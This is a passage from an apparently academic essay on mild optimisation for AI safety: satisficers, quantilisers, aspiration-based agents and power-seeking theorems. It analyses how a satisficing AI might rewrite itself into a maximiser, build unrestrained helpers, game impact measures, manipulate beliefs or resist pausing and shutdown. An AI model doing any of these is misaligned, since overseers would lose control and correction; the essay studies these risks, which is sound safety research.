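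Simon doubted that people could use the search-cost rule in most real decisions, because it requires them to estimate the costs and benefits of more searching when the decision is already too complicated for them. This objection is weaker for a superintelligent system, which could make better estimates. But no system could examine every sequence of actions open to it in the real world. Even in chess, sixteen moves allow 10²⁴ sequences. A superintelligent system would presumably also have to search a little, set a standard and stop, though its standard would be much higher than ours unless someone had fixed it lower.

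### Choosing the lesser option when the better one is free

When searching takes almost no time or resources, an agent will often know of a better option that it could choose without giving anything up. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether it would be reasonable to turn that option down. According to the philosopher Chris Tucker, there is a consensus on the easier case, that an agent that doesn't know all its options may take the best one it knows of, if that is good enough.

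Michael Slote thinks an agent may knowingly choose less than the best. His best-known example is an office worker who has had a good lunch and turns down a free snack they would enjoy, because they are fine as they are. *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* argues that we can deny that individual rationality requires doing the best one can for oneself without falling into "conceptual confusion or contradiction". If Slote is right, a superintelligent system could paint one car, see that a second coat would be free and slightly better, and leave it without making a mistake. But his view only permits this moderation, and gives us no reason to expect it from a system that nobody has made moderate.

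The office worker also isn't indifferent, unlike the agent assumed in the indifference argument. They agree that having the snack would be nicer, but decline it because they don't need it.

Philip Pettit accepts satisficing when an agent knows of no better option, but rejects it when the agent does know of one. His objection is roughly that whatever makes the lesser option worth choosing makes the better one more worth choosing, so the agent has no reason to give for its choice. On this view, if searching for and carrying out the best option took no time or effort, a rational agent would always take it. It would leave the car with one coat only if a second coat had some drawback by its own standards.

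In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) attacks the moral version of satisficing, on which an act is right if its results are good enough. He formulates several versions and objects that all of them permit someone to bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one. Satisficing permits a machine to do the same. Suppose the car's owner has booked a body shop that will succeed with probability 0.999. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 may cancel the booking and use its own spray can, which succeeds with probability 0.96. The rule does not require an agent to leave things alone once it has done enough, though people usually picture a satisficer that way.

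Richard Yetter Chappell tries to repair the moral theory by taking effort into account. As Slater describes it in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, Chappell's version limits how much willpower a situation can demand of people, but requires them to do at least as much good as they could with the effort they actually make. Slater is not persuaded. If no option took a machine any willpower, the rule would, oddly, require the best one, because it would take no more effort than the others.

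Thomas Hurka, in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, takes a middle position by distinguishing two kinds of threshold. A comparative threshold is a reasonable share of the best result available. Hurka rejects this for values such as pleasure and relief from pain, because it would let someone end only part of a person's agony when they could end all of it without any sacrifice. He finds an absolute threshold attractive, meaning a fixed level, such as "reasonably content", above which there is no duty to improve things further.

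The distinction matters even more for an agent whose abilities grow. If the threshold is 90% of the pink cars it could make, the agent has to make nine when it can make ten, and 900 million when it can make a billion. A threshold of one car stays the same however capable the agent becomes. Simon's rising aspirations behave more like the comparative kind of threshold.

David Schmidtz's *Rationality within Reason* (1992) gives satisficing a more practical role. He finds it hard to see the point of choosing a worse option from a list one has already ranked, but people usually have no such list, and they have other things to do. Someone buying toothpaste could try to find the exact point at which comparing brands stops being worth the trouble, but that is itself a search, and toothpaste isn't important enough to justify it. It is better to take the first satisfactory brand. People who want their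 lives as a whole to go as well as possible will therefore routinely satisfice about smaller matters. Michael Byron likewise defends satisficing as a means to doing well overall.

This is the most convincing account of why satisficing makes sense for people, but it applies poorly to the agent with one car to paint. If the pink car is all that agent cares about, it has no other projects to save its effort for, so it may as well use every spare hour and joule to make it slightly more likely that the car is pink. An agent with many goals does have a reason to stop working on one of them, but only because it wants to start on another.

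Schmidtz also suggests that the more exactly we know what we want, the more reason we have to satisfice. He mentions a friend who listed the features he wanted in a house, resolved to buy the first one with at least 85% of them, and bought the first house he saw. But he suggests that knowing more about our alternatives favours optimising, because it makes the best one easier to pick out. A superintelligent system asked for a pink car would know exactly what it wanted and a great deal about its alternatives, so the first consideration would favour satisficing and the second would favour optimising.

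However, a satisficer with a fixed threshold would not search longer just because searching became easier. Metapsychology's review of *Satisficing and Maximizing*, a collection of essays by Schmidtz, Byron and others, explains that a real satisficer in Schmidtz's sense stops because the option is good enough, regardless of how much effort more searching would take. So easier thinking removes the main reason for adopting a threshold, but it doesn't affect an agent that keeps one. Whether a very capable agent would keep its threshold is a separate question.

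The threshold for "good enough" need not be modest. Schmidtz gives the example of a person whose goal is to be a millionaire by thirty. That person may be a satisficer with an immoderate idea of what is satisfactory, while another person may be an optimiser who wants very little. Similarly, a system that stops as soon as it has a galaxy's worth of pink cars is still satisficing.

### Why a capped goal does not end the work

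A maximiser with a very small goal will still chase tiny gains in certainty, as the example of the guarded body shops showed. According to Arbital, if for every plan there is a better one that uses one more erg, a tiny unit of energy, the agent will use up all the energy in the universe. This can happen even when the goal is worth at most 1, because the agent can always get a little closer to that maximum.

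Painting the car doesn't give the agent a reason to stop, because it can't be completely sure that it succeeded. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the paint has a fault, and each inspection lets the agent find and repair 99% of the faults that remain. One inspection reduces the chance of a fault to one in 10,000, and a second reduces it to one in a million. Each further inspection would reduce it again, so the agent always has a reason to do another. Stuart Armstrong, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, imagines the same behaviour in an agent that has to make a limited number of paperclips, a common example of a harmless goal in this field. It would "obsessively count" the ones it already had.

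A real computer might run out of decimal places first. A program that stores the chance of success as an ordinary 64-bit number can't distinguish it from 1 when the chance of failure is below about 10⁻¹⁶. All the remaining plans then tie, as the indifference argument requires. But the tie gives the agent no reason to stop, and a programmer could remove it by storing the chance of failure instead.

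A cost on effort does give the agent a reason to stop. Suppose x units of effort leave a failure chance of e⁻ˣ, so that each unit removes about 63% of the remaining risk, and each unit costs c, as a fraction of the value of the goal. The agent wants to make its total loss, e⁻ˣ + cx, as small as possible. A little more effort reduces the first term at a rate of e⁻ˣ and increases the second at a rate of c. The two rates are equal when

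x = ln(1/c).

The agent stops after 6.9 units of effort if the penalty is 0.001 per unit, and after 20.7 if it is a billionth. Cutting the penalty by a factor of a million therefore only triples the effort, and even a penalty of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would stop the agent at about 230 units. A tiny penalty is enough to make the agent much milder than one that uses up the universe.

But this result depends heavily on how quickly effort reduces risk. Suppose instead that x units of effort leave a failure chance of 1/x, so that halving the risk always means doubling the effort. If each unit carries a penalty of c, the agent stops at 1/√c units, which is about 32 for a penalty of 0.001, about 31,600 for a billionth, and 10⁵⁰ for 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Repeated independent checks might reduce risk at the earlier, faster rate. But a very capable agent would be left with doubts that would probably shrink more slowly, such as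 whether all its cameras share a fault it has never thought of.

The cost also has to include harm to other people. Suppose each unit of effort does 0.01 worth of harm to the neighbours, through noise, fumes and blocked roads, on the same scale as the value of the car. Someone who counted that harm would stop at about 4.6 units, with a 99% chance of success. An agent that counts only its own cost of a billionth per unit goes on to 20.7. The extra 16.1 units do about 0.16 worth of harm to raise the chance of success by 0.01. Economists would call this harm an externality, like pollution that a factory doesn't pay for.

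A designer could penalise the agent for its effects on everything else, which researchers call a low-impact requirement. Arbital treats this as a separate property from mild optimisation, because a maximiser with such a penalty would try as hard as possible to reduce its measured impact to zero. If the measure had a subtle flaw, the maximiser would probably find it. For instance, if the measure relied on complaints from the neighbours, the agent would have a reason to stop them complaining. Arbital therefore recommends combining a small, achievable goal with a penalty on impact and an agent that doesn't try very hard to optimise either.

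### Capping the outcome and capping the expectation

A satisficer's cap can apply to a plan's expected result or to each possible outcome, and the two lead to very different behaviour. Armstrong describes a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips that is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten, since the expected number is then 9. A reader replied that this satisficer in effect values a plan at min(E[paperclips], 9), the smaller of 9 and the expected number of paperclips. The reader thought it more natural to use E[min(paperclips, 9)], which caps each possible outcome before taking the average.

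The reader's example is a gamble that produces 10¹⁰¹ paperclips with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and none otherwise, so its expected output is 10 paperclips. The first two plans in the table are added for comparison.

| Plan | Expected paperclips | Value if the expectation is capped at 9 | Value if the outcome is capped at 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 paperclips for certain | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 90% chance of 10 paperclips | 9 | 9 | 8.1 |
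| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips | 10 | 9 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

An agent that caps the expectation is indifferent between these plans, and could choose one that is practically certain to produce nothing. Such an agent indeed has no reason to rank its means, but its owner will probably get no paperclips. An agent that caps the outcome rejects the gamble, but never finishes counting. Other readers suggested building the satisfaction into the utility function itself. Armstrong answered that this only produces a maximiser with a bounded utility function, which is equivalent to the capped goal.

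Requiring the agent to stay satisfied doesn't help much. One reply under the post considers an agent that must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold in future. Once it reached the threshold, it could blind itself or switch itself off, because it would then receive no bad news that could lower its expected utility.

Combining the pieces works better. Suppose the agent counts only the first pink car, accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of producing it, and chooses the acceptable plan that takes the least effort. It rejects wild gambles, and it has no reason to buy ten body shops or post guards, because it gains nothing from raising the probability above 0.95. Of the three options in the earlier table, it takes the spray can. But like any lazy agent, it will skip every step it can while keeping a 0.95 chance of a pink car, including the masking tape that would have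 kept paint off the car parked next to it.

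## Whether an agent that settles for enough stays that way

An agent that paints one car and stops is reassuring only if it stays that way. A superintelligent system could probably rewrite its own code or build other agents, and either plan may be good enough for a satisficer to choose.

### How a satisficer could become a maximiser

In 2011, Stuart Armstrong argued that satisficing undermines itself for this reason. Let U be whatever the agent values, such as the number of paperclips. The argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* has four steps:

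1. A maximiser of U always makes the decision with the highest expected U, while a satisficer sometimes makes a different one.
2. So the expected amount of U is at least as high with a maximiser in charge as with a satisficer.
3. So if a satisficer has a plan that meets its threshold, it can also meet the threshold by turning into a maximiser and letting that maximiser carry out the plan.
4. If the plan is complicated and self-modification is simple, turning into a maximiser is the easier way.

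Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless someone has programmed them with exceptionally good rules against this trick and its variants.

Step 2 is nearly true by definition. Armstrong allows an exception for a world where others punish an agent for being a maximiser. One reader objected that a satisficer might turn down risky bets that a maximiser would take. Armstrong agreed, but replied that this caution is why the satisficer produces less U on average.

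The move from step 3 to step 4 is weaker. Step 3 shows that becoming a maximiser is acceptable, but so is using the spray can, and a plain satisficer has no reason to prefer either. Step 4 adds that the rewrite is easier, which matters only to an agent that dislikes effort. So a plain satisficer may become a maximiser, and a lazy one will whenever that takes the least effort.

A satisficer may become a maximiser, and the change tends to go only one way. *Agents that don’t become maximisers*, a later post by Armstrong, explains that a satisficer can make any choice a maximiser would make, but not the reverse. Suppose a satisficer repeatedly makes decisions about its own design, and each time 1% of the acceptable options would permanently turn it into a maximiser. If it picks among them at random, it has a 37% chance of still being a satisficer after 100 decisions, and a 0.004% chance after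 1,000. To prevent this, a designer has to specify how the agent chooses between acceptable plans, which the definition of a satisficer leaves open.

A reader called BruceyB described a case in which a satisficer needs to change. Sally's target is 9 paperclips in expectation, and she is about to go on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, because 9 meets her target.

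| Sally's choice before the toss | If she loses | If she wins | Expected paperclips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay a satisficer | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Become a maximiser | 8 | 10 | 9 |

Staying as she is leaves her short of her target, and becoming a maximiser just reaches it, so she rewrites herself.

Sally could get the same result with a much smaller change. If she could resolve before the toss to refuse the first prize, and keep to it, she would expect 9 paperclips without becoming a maximiser in the rest of her life. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne recommended this ability to bind oneself. Armstrong responds to this kind of point that a satisficer which picks whole strategies would behave like a maximiser anyway. On this game show it would, but only because Sally's target is the highest expectation available. She could meet a target of 8.7 by refusing the first prize 40% of the time, and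 a target of 8.5 by playing as a satisficer.

The pressure to maximise therefore comes from a target that is close to the best the agent can do. A superintelligent system that needs a 0.95 chance of one pink car has a much easier task than Sally, since it would probably know many plans that are good enough. As Armstrong suggests, it might still rewrite itself as a precaution if it couldn't work out its later choices in advance, but it would have little need to if it already had a good plan.

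### Approving of one's own way of deciding

Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A satisficer approves of its current way of deciding, so it would accept building another satisficer. But it also approves of other ways, including maximising, so it has no reason to keep its current one. Similarly, someone content with any train that arrives before noon would be equally happy with the 10:15 or the 11:05.

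A maximiser usually has a stronger reason than a satisficer to stay as it is, because by its own standard no other way of deciding does better and most do worse. In *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong argues that satisficers are not even reflectively consistent, because in some situations, like Sally's, they would rather be maximisers.

An agent that settles for enough could become a maximiser without a dramatic rewrite. Arbital points out that at many steps in a system's thinking, taking the highest-ranked option is just as easy as taking a random high-ranked one. Even a thermostat steers one small part of the world towards a particular state, and a system working on a large project might set up thousands of such devices. Anyone writing a rule against building maximisers would have to decide where to draw the line between them and thermostats.

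### Getting something else to do the work

An agent can also stay as it is and build a maximiser to do the job. One of Armstrong's readers thought this was the real problem with satisficers. Building a helper that gathers as much as it can is often a simple way to get enough of something, and the helper may keep going after its maker has enough.

A lazy agent will build a helper if that takes less effort than doing the job itself. Suppose painting a car takes 10 units of effort and building a tireless helper takes 200. The agent will do the painting itself if there are fewer than twenty cars and delegate it if there are more. If the helper took only 5 units to build, the agent would delegate even a single car. Greater intelligence would make both tasks easier, but it would probably help more with writing software than with spraying paint, so a more capable agent would have reason to delegate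 smaller jobs.

The obvious repair is to count the helper's effort as well as the agent's own. A plan in which a helper uses 1,000 units of effort on a job that the agent could do with 10 would then be among the worst available. Arbital calls for such a measure, and allows a helper that is as mild as the agent that made it. But if the measure misses some forms of help, a lazy agent has a reason to use them.

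In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares extend their warning about lazy systems to a system that doesn't mind work and just does whatever gets the job done. Once such a system is clever enough, building another mind to do the task may be about as easy as doing it directly. The system might also "cure" its own laziness if it found a lazy enough way to do so.

*If Anyone Builds It* adds, in its discussion of robust laziness, that lazy people are not necessarily easy to satisfy. Its example is a person who claims to have no large ambitions but might consider wiping out malaria if a friendly genie offered to do it and honestly listed the side effects. As an agent grows more capable, it can change more of the world with the same small effort, so laziness holds it back less and less.

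This is a good argument against relying on an agent that dislikes only its own effort, but it doesn't apply to one that also dislikes setting other things to work. Whether training could produce such an agent is a separate question. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a large international effort to train an AI on tasks that penalise it for doing too much or persisting too long, since they doubt companies would pay for this. They expect the training to create "something like a surface patch". The AI might talk like a lazy person, turn down some temptations to build dangerous servants, and even be somewhat lazy. But they predict that its laziness would not last once developers had pushed it far enough to cure cancer and it had begun to reflect on and modify itself.

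The argument about the servant does not establish this. If an agent had thoroughly learned to count its helpers' work along with its own, laziness would give it no reason to build a harder-working helper, so the prediction has to be that training won't produce such an agent. That prediction rests on the view that pushing toward a goal without restraint is a simpler pattern of planning than pushing with restraint. This is a reason to doubt that training would produce the agent, but experiments are needed to find out how much simpler the unrestrained pattern is, and how strongly training favours simple patterns over ones that it directly rewards. Developers could train a model to stop early, then improve its abilities and see whether it still stops. If it did, that would count somewhat against the prediction, though it couldn't settle what happens in a system able to redesign itself.

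### Reasons to stay the same

An agent that already expects to reach its threshold gains nothing by changing its code. A reader made this point to Armstrong, who replied that agents would often fall short. That seems right for demanding targets. But such an agent could make the same decisions as a maximiser until it reached its target, and then stop, without changing its code.

A cap on the goal also removes Sally's reason to change. If paperclips beyond the ninth were worthless, the 10 would be worth no more to her than the 9, and she would expect 8.5 units of value whichever option she took. But an agent with a capped goal is already a maximiser, and it may still put great effort into making sure it gets its nine paperclips.

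Rewriting also carries risks. Suppose a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 could paint the car directly with a 0.96 chance of success, or build a maximiser that would succeed with probability 0.9999 if it had the right goal. If there is a 6% chance that a mistake gives the maximiser some other goal and leaves the car unpainted, the plan's chance of success falls to about 0.94, and the satisficer has to reject it. If the chance of a mistake is 4%, the plan has about a 0.96 chance of success and is good enough. The risk of mistakes is therefore the strongest protection against rewriting in agents that are bad at building other agents, which a superintelligent system presumably wouldn't be.

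Another reader thought a satisficer might avoid taking over the world because the attempt would arouse opposition, and might instead make modest demands that others would grant. This again depends on the attempt's chance of success. An agent with a threshold of 0.95 would reject an attempt with a 50% chance of failure but could accept one that is almost certain to succeed.

A more robust solution is to put a ceiling on what the agent will accept. In a 2017 post, Armstrong calls one such design a doubly-bounded satisficer. It accepts only an expected utility within a set range. If Sally's range ran from 8.4 to 8.8, she could stay a satisficer and expect 8.5, but she could not become a maximiser and expect 9. Armstrong thinks this is less bizarre than it sounds, because the extreme plan a maximiser would choose is the one most likely to have dangerous side effects that nobody foresaw, and a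 ceiling can exclude it.

Armstrong says only that the design doesn't turn into a maximiser "directly", and doesn't think it useful as it stands. One weakness is that the ceiling applies only to the expected number of cars. An agent that must produce between 0.9 and 1.1 pink cars in expectation could build a machine that paints a billion cars and give it a one-in-a-billion chance of launching. The expected number is exactly 1, so the agent meets its target, but it has built a maximiser that it will almost certainly never switch on.

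### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser, a design that limits how far an agent's choices can depart from ordinary ones. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantiliser starts from a trusted range of actions, each with a probability, such as the chance that a human would take it. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of them at random. If we asked a thousand people to get a car painted pink, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would act like someone drawn at random from the ten with the best plans.

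Taylor's guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted range, and P(a) the probability that the quantiliser takes it. The quantiliser discards the worst actions, which leaves a total probability of q, and then scales up the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. That means multiplying them by 1/q, so for every action

P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a would do, which can be zero but not negative. If we multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all the actions, we get

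Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantiliser's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of an action drawn from the trusted range. So the quantiliser does, on average, at most 1/q times as much harm as an action drawn from that range. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is or which actions cause it. A maximiser has no such bound, because it can choose, with probability 1, an action that a human would almost never take.

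Taylor also showed that quantilising is the best strategy with this kind of guarantee. If no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as it was, an agent gets the most expected utility by raising the probabilities of the best actions to that limit and dropping the others.

The downside depends on how small q is. The table is for a case where the quality of actions in the trusted range is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a choice from that range has a one-in-a-million risk of disaster.

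| q | Average quality | Highest possible risk per choice | Highest possible risk over 1,000 choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (plain imitation) | 0.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 1 in 1,000 | no useful limit |

Going from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 improves the average quality by 0.045 and multiplies the possible risk by ten. A system that works all day could easily make a thousand choices, and at a risk of one in ten thousand per choice, the bound then allows a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

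The same trade-off determines the best value of q. If an action from the trusted range does k worth of harm on average, on the same scale as quality, the quantiliser's result is worth 1 − q/2 − k/q in the worst case. This is highest when q = √(2k), as long as that is no more than 1. The agent then accepts only actions with a quality of at least 1 − √(2k), which is exactly the stopping rule for a search in which each look subtracts k from the result. The two problems match because an agent with q = 0.02 chooses as if it had drawn about fifty actions from the range, and in the worst case it does as much harm as all fifty combined.

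If a disaster would be as bad as losing 200 pink cars, a one-in-a-million risk gives k = 0.0002, and q should be 0.02. If it would be as bad as losing a million pink cars, the same risk gives k = 1. The quantiliser should then only imitate, and leaving the car alone would be better still.

The one-in-ten figure assumes that a disaster comes from a single choice, but several choices could combine to cause one. Suppose that taking over a paint company requires five steps, and that people with a car to paint would take each step one time in a hundred, independently of the others. They would take all five about once in ten billion jobs. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 will take all five with certainty if each step ranks highest when it comes up.

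An agent could avoid this by choosing among whole plans instead of single steps. The bound would then cover combinations of steps too, but the agent would lose most of its advantage. If a plan consists of a thousand independent choices with qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best 1% of plans average only about 0.52 per choice, compared with 0.995 for an agent that quantilises each choice separately. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a method for Markov decision processes that finds the best policy about as efficiently as ordinary optimisation does. However, the method assumes independent costs, which doesn't hold for harms like the five-step takeover.

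Quantilisers have a much better answer to the delegation problem than satisficers do. Building a maximiser may be a good way to reach a satisficer's threshold, but it isn't a way to pick at random from the top 1% of what people do. MIRI argues that a quantiliser will avoid such delegation if it is bizarre by the standards of the trusted range. The bound limits how often the quantiliser can delegate. If one person in ten million would hand the job to a powerful maximiser, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 does so at most once in a hundred thousand jobs. But if one person in a hundred would, the bound allows it every time. Programmers now hand work to AI agents every day, so delegation may no longer be strange in a range based on what people actually do.

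In *When to use quantilization*, Ryan Carey treats the true value of an action as the value the designer wrote down plus a hidden part that the designer forgot. If the hidden part can only make things worse, quantilising has the best guarantee. Carey's reasoning is that teachers may leave some failures out of their instructions, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If hidden losses have a limit and hidden gains don't, either full optimisation or plain imitation has the better guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitation is safe.

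Suppose that half the actions in the trusted range have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden harm of 1,000. A person who picks among them breaks even on average. A quantiliser keeps only the actions that rank highest by the written measure, and all of these could be harmful. Carey thinks a fully general task may well be like this, since ordinary actions can have enormous good or bad consequences far in the future.

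Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested the method on three simple games, using human demonstrations as the trusted range. In each game, the agent received a flawed measure of success. In one, a car had to get out of a valley and reach a finish line, but the measure rewarded being far to the right, so the ordinary optimiser parked the car on the right-hand hill. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but the measure rewarded leaning, so the optimiser made the robot lean over and fall. In the third, a pinball game, the optimiser scored by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

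The quantilisers did better than the optimisers by the true measure in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 was substantially better at hopping, but quantilisers were somewhat worse at the car game and at pinball, the only game where the theory gave a guarantee. They fell short partly because a real quantiliser has to learn the trusted range from a limited number of examples (380 for pinball). The experiments support quantilising as a defence against a bad measure, but they give little reason to expect it to reliably beat imitation of good demonstrations.

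A quantiliser's biggest sacrifice is in new ideas. If people would come up with a particular cure for cancer once in a billion attempts, a quantiliser needs a q of about one in a billion to find it reliably in a single choice. Its expected harm could then be up to a billion times that of the trusted range, so the guarantee is worth almost nothing. Arbital raises a related long-run concern that a quantiliser's plans would fall short of very good futures if those futures were very unlikely to begin with. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says satisficers and quantilisers are unlikely to be worth their drawbacks as safeguards, because they restrict an agent's planning and actions everywhere, including where full effort would do no harm.

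### Aiming for a target

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have designed agents that aim for a target and treat overshooting it as a failure. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), the user gives the agent a set of acceptable results, called an aspiration. For example, the aspiration might be to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The agent has to keep the expected totals inside that set.

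With a single quantity, the method is fairly simple. Suppose the target is three pink cars on average. A small body shop can paint up to two cars, and a large one takes only orders of four to ten. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It works out the lowest and highest expected totals that each action could lead to.
2. It picks an action in any way it likes, such as the small shop, and sets that action's target as close to three as possible, which is two.
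3. It finds a second action that errs in the other direction. For the large shop, the closest target is four.
4. It chooses between them with probabilities that make the average come out right, in this case by tossing a fair coin.
5. It keeps the target that belongs to the chosen action and repeats the procedure at the next step.

The agent ends up with two cars or four, never ten, although ten is possible. If luck changes what it can achieve, it moves its target to the same relative position between the new lowest and highest totals. Dima and colleagues prove that the procedure always meets a feasible aspiration if the agent's model of the world is correct.

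Since many plans meet the target, the agent can choose among them for safety. The paper suggests avoiding situations from which the agent could cause great disorder in the world, whether on purpose or through a malfunction, and staying close to what humans or other trusted agents would do. It advises against strictly minimising either the potential for disorder or the departure from trusted behaviour, since that would bring back the problem of extreme choices. Instead, the agent should favour safer actions while still choosing partly at random, on the grounds that a random adequate action is very unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way.

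Users can also set limits on the probabilities of events. For the paint job, they might require at least a 95% chance of a pink car and at most a 0.1% chance of paint on the car next to it. This would make a lazy agent put up the masking tape, but only because someone thought to include a limit for the neighbouring car.

This design can even reverse the drift that worried Armstrong. If the acceptable results range from some minimum up to the maximum possible, the agent starts as a satisficer. But the range can shrink as the agent passes it from one step to the next, until the top falls below the maximum possible. Maximising is then no longer acceptable, so the satisficer has become less of a maximiser. The paper's guarantee doesn't extend to helpers the agent builds. A helper that painted as many cars as possible would overshoot the target, but one that tried as hard as it could to hit the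 target exactly would not.

The guarantee requires the agent to have a complete model with the right probabilities, a finite number of situations, and no way to return to a situation it has left. The calculation grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations. A world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ situations, so an exact calculation is infeasible for most real tasks. The guarantee also applies only to the average, so the agent may miss its target on any particular day. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that keep the total from varying much.

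An agent could learn instead of relying on a complete model, but the exact guarantee would be lost. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* (2023) adapted two standard learning methods to aim for a set expected gain, and reported promising but preliminary results on simple tasks where an agent repeatedly chooses among several options with uncertain rewards. Dima and colleagues also had only preliminary results for learning with a single quantity.

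Heitzig's more recent work has moved back towards maximising, in a softened form. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) describe agents that try to increase people's power, which is roughly the number of different goals they can attain. Someone who can reliably attain any one of eight goals has 3 bits of power, and the total across people gives the most weight to those with the least. The agent doesn't need to know which goals people have.

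"Softly" means that the agent chooses better actions more often but not always, and a parameter β sets how much more often. The agent scores each action by how much disempowerment it expects to follow, and an action with half the score of another is 2^β times as likely to be chosen. With β = 1 the agent picks the lower-scoring action twice as often, and with β = 10 about a thousand times as often, so a designer who sets β high can remove almost all of the softness.

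The 2025 paper reports encouraging behaviour from a test of the idea in a small grid world. Heitzig and Potham develop the theory and leave further experiments to a companion paper. These agents lack the upper limit that made the earlier design mild, because there is always more power to give people. The 2025 paper warns that they might manipulate what people believe and might sometimes refuse to be paused. An agent that expects to do a lot of good by continuing has a reason to resist a pause, even if that good is other people's freedom to choose.

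## What the power-seeking theorems say about an agent that accepts any sufficient outcome

A plain satisficer has neither a quantiliser's trusted range nor a target it must not overshoot, and the simplest guess is that it picks one of the acceptable plans at random. Theorems about power-seeking give a reason to doubt that this is harmless, at least when a powerless agent cannot reach most of the acceptable outcomes. Even with no interest in power, the satisficer may then be more likely to take over the world than to leave it alone.

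Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave Bostrom's informal thesis a mathematical form. They work with Markov decision processes in which the reward depends only on the agent's state, and they define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, γ is the discount factor, and V*(s, γ) is the most reward an agent starting in s could expect to collect. E is the average over a range of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for already being in s, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, which is the average value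 of the larger of two such numbers.

This measure depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the only goal under consideration is to be switched off, the "off" state has the most power of all. Turner and colleagues therefore compare relabellings. A relabelling keeps the numbers in a reward function but swaps which states get them, and all the relabelled versions of one function make up its orbit. They count an action a as favoured over an action b "for most" reward functions when, in every orbit,

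number of versions where a is optimal and b is not ≥ number where b is optimal and a is not.

The theorem concerns a choice between two actions, a and b. Suppose the agent can reach the states beyond a and b only by taking one of those actions, and the options after a include a copy of the options after b. This means that swapping some pairs of states turns every course open after b into a course open after a. Then the agent favours a over b for most reward functions, whatever the discount factor.

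The proof works by counting reward functions. If only b is optimal for a reward function, swapping the rewards of the paired states makes only a optimal. Different functions remain different after the swap, so every function that favours b has its own partner that favours a.

Turner and colleagues apply a related result to shutdown. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, while a running agent can usually settle in many others. For most reward functions, at least one of those is better than being off. The same holds in the video game Pac-Man if we keep the rules but replace the score with other reward functions. A player who walks into a nearby ghost gets one "game over" screen, but one who avoids it can still reach thousands of other end states. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the real score.

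### Choosing at random among sufficient outcomes

So far the agent has been a perfect maximiser. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a much weaker condition, which they call retargetability. Let f(B | θ) be the probability that an agent with the setting θ, such as a utility function, ends up with an outcome in the set B. The agent's way of choosing is retargetable n times from A to B if every setting that makes A likelier has n relabelled versions that make B likelier, with no version counted twice. It follows that, in every orbit,

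number of settings with f(B | θ) > f(A | θ) ≥ n × number with f(A | θ) > f(B | θ).

If B contains 500 copies of A, for example, at least 500 times as many settings favour B as favour A. This holds for maximisers, for agents that choose the worst option, and for agents that draw a few options at random and keep the best. It also holds for quantilisers whose base distribution gives every outcome the same probability, and for satisficers that choose at random among sufficient outcomes. It doesn't hold for an agent that takes the same option whatever its setting.

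In a small example, a satisficing robot stands at a fork with a cherry on one side and an apple and a banana on the other. We assign utilities of 3, 2 and 1 to the three fruits in all six possible ways. Each time, the robot picks at random among the fruits worth at least 2.

| Cherry | Apple | Banana | Good enough | Chance of the cherry | Chance of the apple or banana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
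| 3 | 2 | 1 | cherry, apple | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | cherry, banana | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | cherry, apple | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | cherry, banana | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | apple, banana | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | apple, banana | 0 | 1 |

The cherry is never likelier than the other two together. Its average chance is 4/6 × 1/2, or 1/3.

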